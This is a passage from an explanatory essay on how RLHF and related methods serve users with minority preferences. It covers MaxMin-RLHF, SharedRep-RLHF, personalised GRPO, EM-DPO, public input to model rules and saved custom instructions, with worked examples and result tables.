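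This calculation compares one group's rewards with another's, which Bradley-Terry data do not justify. Adding one point to all of the religious group's rewards would not change how well the rewards fit the data, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero point for the groups' rewards, and this choice can affect which group gets help.

A small group creates a further problem because its reward model learns from few comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) explain in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from that group. With 5% of the data, a minority's error would be more than four times as large as the majority's. Training would then give heavy weight to a poor estimate of what the minority likes.

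One remedy assumes that groups share some tastes. For example, religious and secular users may both want a condolence letter that is warm and gets the dead person's name right. The reward model learns a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons, and each group gets its own weights on those traits. The minority's few comparisons are then needed mainly to estimate its weights. But if only the minority cares about a trait, the majority's data provide little information about that trait's value.

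Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on simulated groups. In one test, the majority wanted short answers to school maths problems and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, while both groups put some weight on correctness. The researchers scored each answer for the minority and compared it with an answer from a model trained on the groups' true rewards. The table shows how often the tested model won, with 50% meaning that the two models were equally good.

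| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 32% | 23% |

SharedRep-RLHF's published gain of "up to 20%" is its lead over MaxMin-RLHF when the minority supplies 5% of the data. When the minority supplied 15% or more, MaxMin-RLHF served it better, so sharing traits seemed to help only when the group was very small. But in a second test, on film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF scored 1 to 8 points higher at every minority share.

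The maths results are too erratic to establish where one method overtakes the other. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%, and SharedRep-RLHF did worse with 20% than with 1%, although more data about a group should not make a model serve that group worse. The models were also small, and formulas generated all the preferences.

### Judging a response against the group's own record

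Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to a prompt. It makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average of that batch and less probable if it is below. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the batch average with the record of the user's preference group:

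advantage = (reward − group's past average) / group's past standard deviation

For example, letters for religious users might have averaged a reward of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the model then writes four letters for one of these users with rewards of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46, ordinary GRPO makes the first two less probable because they are below the batch average of 0.43. The personalised version reinforces all four, with advantages of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, because even the weakest is well above the average for this group.

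Wang and colleagues at Apple tested this on MovieLens, a record of the films about 6,000 real people watched and rated. A model had to pick the next film in a person's history from several options. The researchers sorted people into clusters and measured the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
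| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

VPL, one of the personalised methods that did badly for minorities in the PAFO experiments, raised average accuracy here but nearly doubled the gap. Personalised GRPO raised average accuracy by about the same amount and narrowed the gap slightly, so its benefit is mostly that it improves the average without adding inequality. In a separate test in the same paper, accuracy rose less, from 63.8% to 65.8%.

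The method depends on meaningful groups, and the gain disappeared when the researchers assigned people to clusters at random. Adding clusters helped up to about 20, but with very many, each had too little data. Someone with a very rare taste will probably share a cluster with people who want something else, and the method then scores her letters by the others' preferences.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

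Developers often don't know which annotators share the same tastes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that ordinary comparisons may not reveal this. In the paper's proof, half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every comparison then splits 50-50, however many people take part, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

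These populations look different with three options. For example, three letters might contain no religious language, a little, and a great deal. Half of the annotators love religious language and half dislike it, and each annotator's reward differs by 3 between neighbouring letters.

| Population | No religion | A little | A great deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves, choosing one of three | 48% | 5% | 48% |
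| Indifferent people, choosing one of three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Both populations would split evenly between any two of these letters. But when people choose among all three, the opposed halves avoid the middle letter, which shows that they are divided.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to generalise this. If each person picks a favourite from at least three options, the choices of an unlimited number of people are enough to recover the full distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the options vary enough in those features, and that the options people are shown do not depend on their tastes.

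Recording who made each comparison also helps, because repeated answers can distinguish people with opposed tastes from people who are indifferent. In the example, a person from either opposed half would give the same answer to a repeated question about neighbouring letters 91% of the time, while an indifferent person would do so half the time. Recovering one person's tastes completely takes far more data, because the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. Shirali and colleagues also found that even minimal information about annotators improves training, and that full feedback from every type of user lets training converge on the best single model.

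*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity. An even split in preferences may reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice between two options, or both. A developer who mistakes indifference for a divided population could train separate models for groups that don't exist.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO to find hidden groups of annotators. The method alternates between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and training a model for each group. The researchers choose the number of groups and start with one copy of the language model for each. Because identical copies can't be used to tell annotators apart, they make the first assignment with a standard clustering method.

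In the first step, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to estimate each annotator's group:

P(group k | choices) = (share of group k × P(choices | group k)) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose two groups are equally common. The first group's model gives a 10% chance of choosing a religious letter over a secular one, and the second group's model gives 80%. An annotator who chooses the religious letter once has an 89% probability of belonging to the second group. If she chooses it in three out of three comparisons, the probability is 99.8%.

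The second step sets each group's share to the average of these probabilities across annotators. It then trains each group's model by DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each choice by the probability that the person who made it belongs to that group. The single choice above would have a weight of 0.89 in training the second model and 0.11 in training the first. The two steps then repeat with the updated models.

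The researchers tested EM-DPO on three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per simulated person. For the two opposites, accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% when the simulated people chose between two options, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. Training with the true labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Adding a third option therefore helped, but accuracy stayed well below what the true labels made possible.

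The results were mixed for simulated people whose answers were based on real polls from four countries. Accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with ordinary DPO for Britain, the smallest group, and 1.3 points higher for Pakistan, but 1.7 points lower for Indonesia and 0.7 points lower for Mexico.

A developer who cannot tell which group a user belongs to still has to combine the groups' models into one. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group would get from its own model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. Adding a constant to a group's scores therefore no longer affects the result, though multiplying them still does. The rule also stops favouring a group once that group's reward is close to the best it could get. The largest regret fell from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the polls, but only from 4.14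 to 3.44 on the personalities.

The algorithm's assumption that people fall into a few types may be its most serious limitation for preference minorities. With four groups and only one user who loves comic verse, it would assign him to the closest group, even if that group doesn't share his taste. The algorithm can also settle on a poor solution if it begins from a bad starting point.

### Learning one user's taste from a few choices

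Learning about each user separately avoids the need for groups. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) give everyone the same multiple-choice questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions. GPT-4o uses the questionnaire to list about 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour. The method then learns how much weight a user gives each feature and trains a model for that user.

FaST uses only a user's own choices to model their preferences, so the majority's preferences cannot override theirs. The data can also stay on the user's device. But the user has to answer dozens of questions before getting any benefit, and the features cover only the answers on offer. Thonet and colleagues found that FaST did best overall among the methods they compared, but their 18 users were invented, and GPT-4o made all the choices for them.

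Data from earlier users can shorten the process of learning a new user's preferences. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built a tutor that answers each of a student's 24 questions twice, in two of six teaching styles, and the student chooses between the answers. The tutor starts each student with a preference prior learned from previous students' choices and updates it after every choice. Because the prior comes from users, it removes the mismatch between annotators and users, at least if earlier users resemble later ones.

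The researchers measured how far both displayed answers fell short of the student's favourite style, beyond what was unavoidable. The method removed between 44% and 48% of the shortfall that random pairs produced. This held for a set of students with individual quirks, such as disliking numbered lists. A language model simulated all the students, but two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons. The model agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. This supports the claim that the simulated choices reflect the written student profiles, but real students may want things that no profile mentions.

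None of the training methods described so far is supported by a test in which people with uncommon preferences judged whether the corrected model served them better. Tests on MovieLens come closest because the dataset records real people's behaviour, but picking someone's next film is very different from writing a letter that person would send.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. But the principles that most participants chose also governed the model's answers to people who had rejected those principles.

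*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process gave no formal guarantees. It suggests borrowing from multi-winner voting, which is used to elect committees. Some multi-winner rules ensure that a united fifth of voters gets roughly a fifth of the seats. However, a group that gets its fair share of the principles may still not get a fair share of the outputs, because a model cannot follow conflicting principles, such as one that favours prayer in condolence letters and another that forbids it.

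OpenAI ran a larger exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable. For each prompt they ranked four answers, three of them written to cover different realistic opinions. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with its rankings most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

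OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some and deferred or rejected others, so in Coyne's terms the public supplied evidence but had no authority over the outcome. The reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as mass political manipulation.

The 80% figure is weak evidence that the rules suit everyone. It would be the same whether every participant disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of participants disagreed with all of them. The model that applied the rules had learned from human preference data, so its rankings may have matched the participants' for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English.

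The exercise was also designed to find preferences that participants shared, so it could do little for people with minority preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) presents the Model Spec as a framework that people can help shape, and OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

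### Instructions that a user writes once

Custom instructions let a user describe her preferences once and have the chatbot apply them to every conversation. A memory feature similarly carries over facts from earlier conversations. Both can make the model's preference prior easier to overcome, though they don't change it.

Castro and colleagues' theory gives a rough idea of how much less effort each letter takes. If the woman at 2 writes one set of instructions and uses it for ten letters, the effort per letter is only a tenth of the effort of writing the instructions, so it makes sense for her to write more. The table applies the theory's formulas to this case, with λ set to 1.

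| | New explanation for each letter | One set of instructions for ten letters |
|---|---|---|
| Information sent (nats) | 0.76 each time | 1.61 once |
| Fidelity error | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Total loss per letter, accurate prior | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| Total loss per letter, censored prior | 1.58 | 0.24 |

Her loss per letter is 0.46 higher with the censored prior than with the accurate one if she explains herself each time, but only 0.03 higher if she uses saved instructions. For the man at 0.8, who accepted the default because correcting a single letter wasn't worth the effort, saving instructions for ten letters lowers the loss per letter from 0.64 to 0.20. In theory, saved instructions therefore also help moderately unusual users who would otherwise never correct the model.

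The calculation assumes that she wants the same thing every time. If her preference varied between letters with a standard deviation of 0.5, because some of her colleagues are religious and others are not, the instructions would add 0.25 to her fidelity error, but she would still be better off than before. The calculation also assumes that the model follows her instructions, but in the PrefEval tests models often failed to follow a stated preference without a reminder.

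Personalisation also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues warn that it can show people fewer views different from their own, and recommend that users be able to see and change the preference group a system has put them in. A memory feature may also store a wrong inference from an old conversation, and users can correct that inference only if they can see it.
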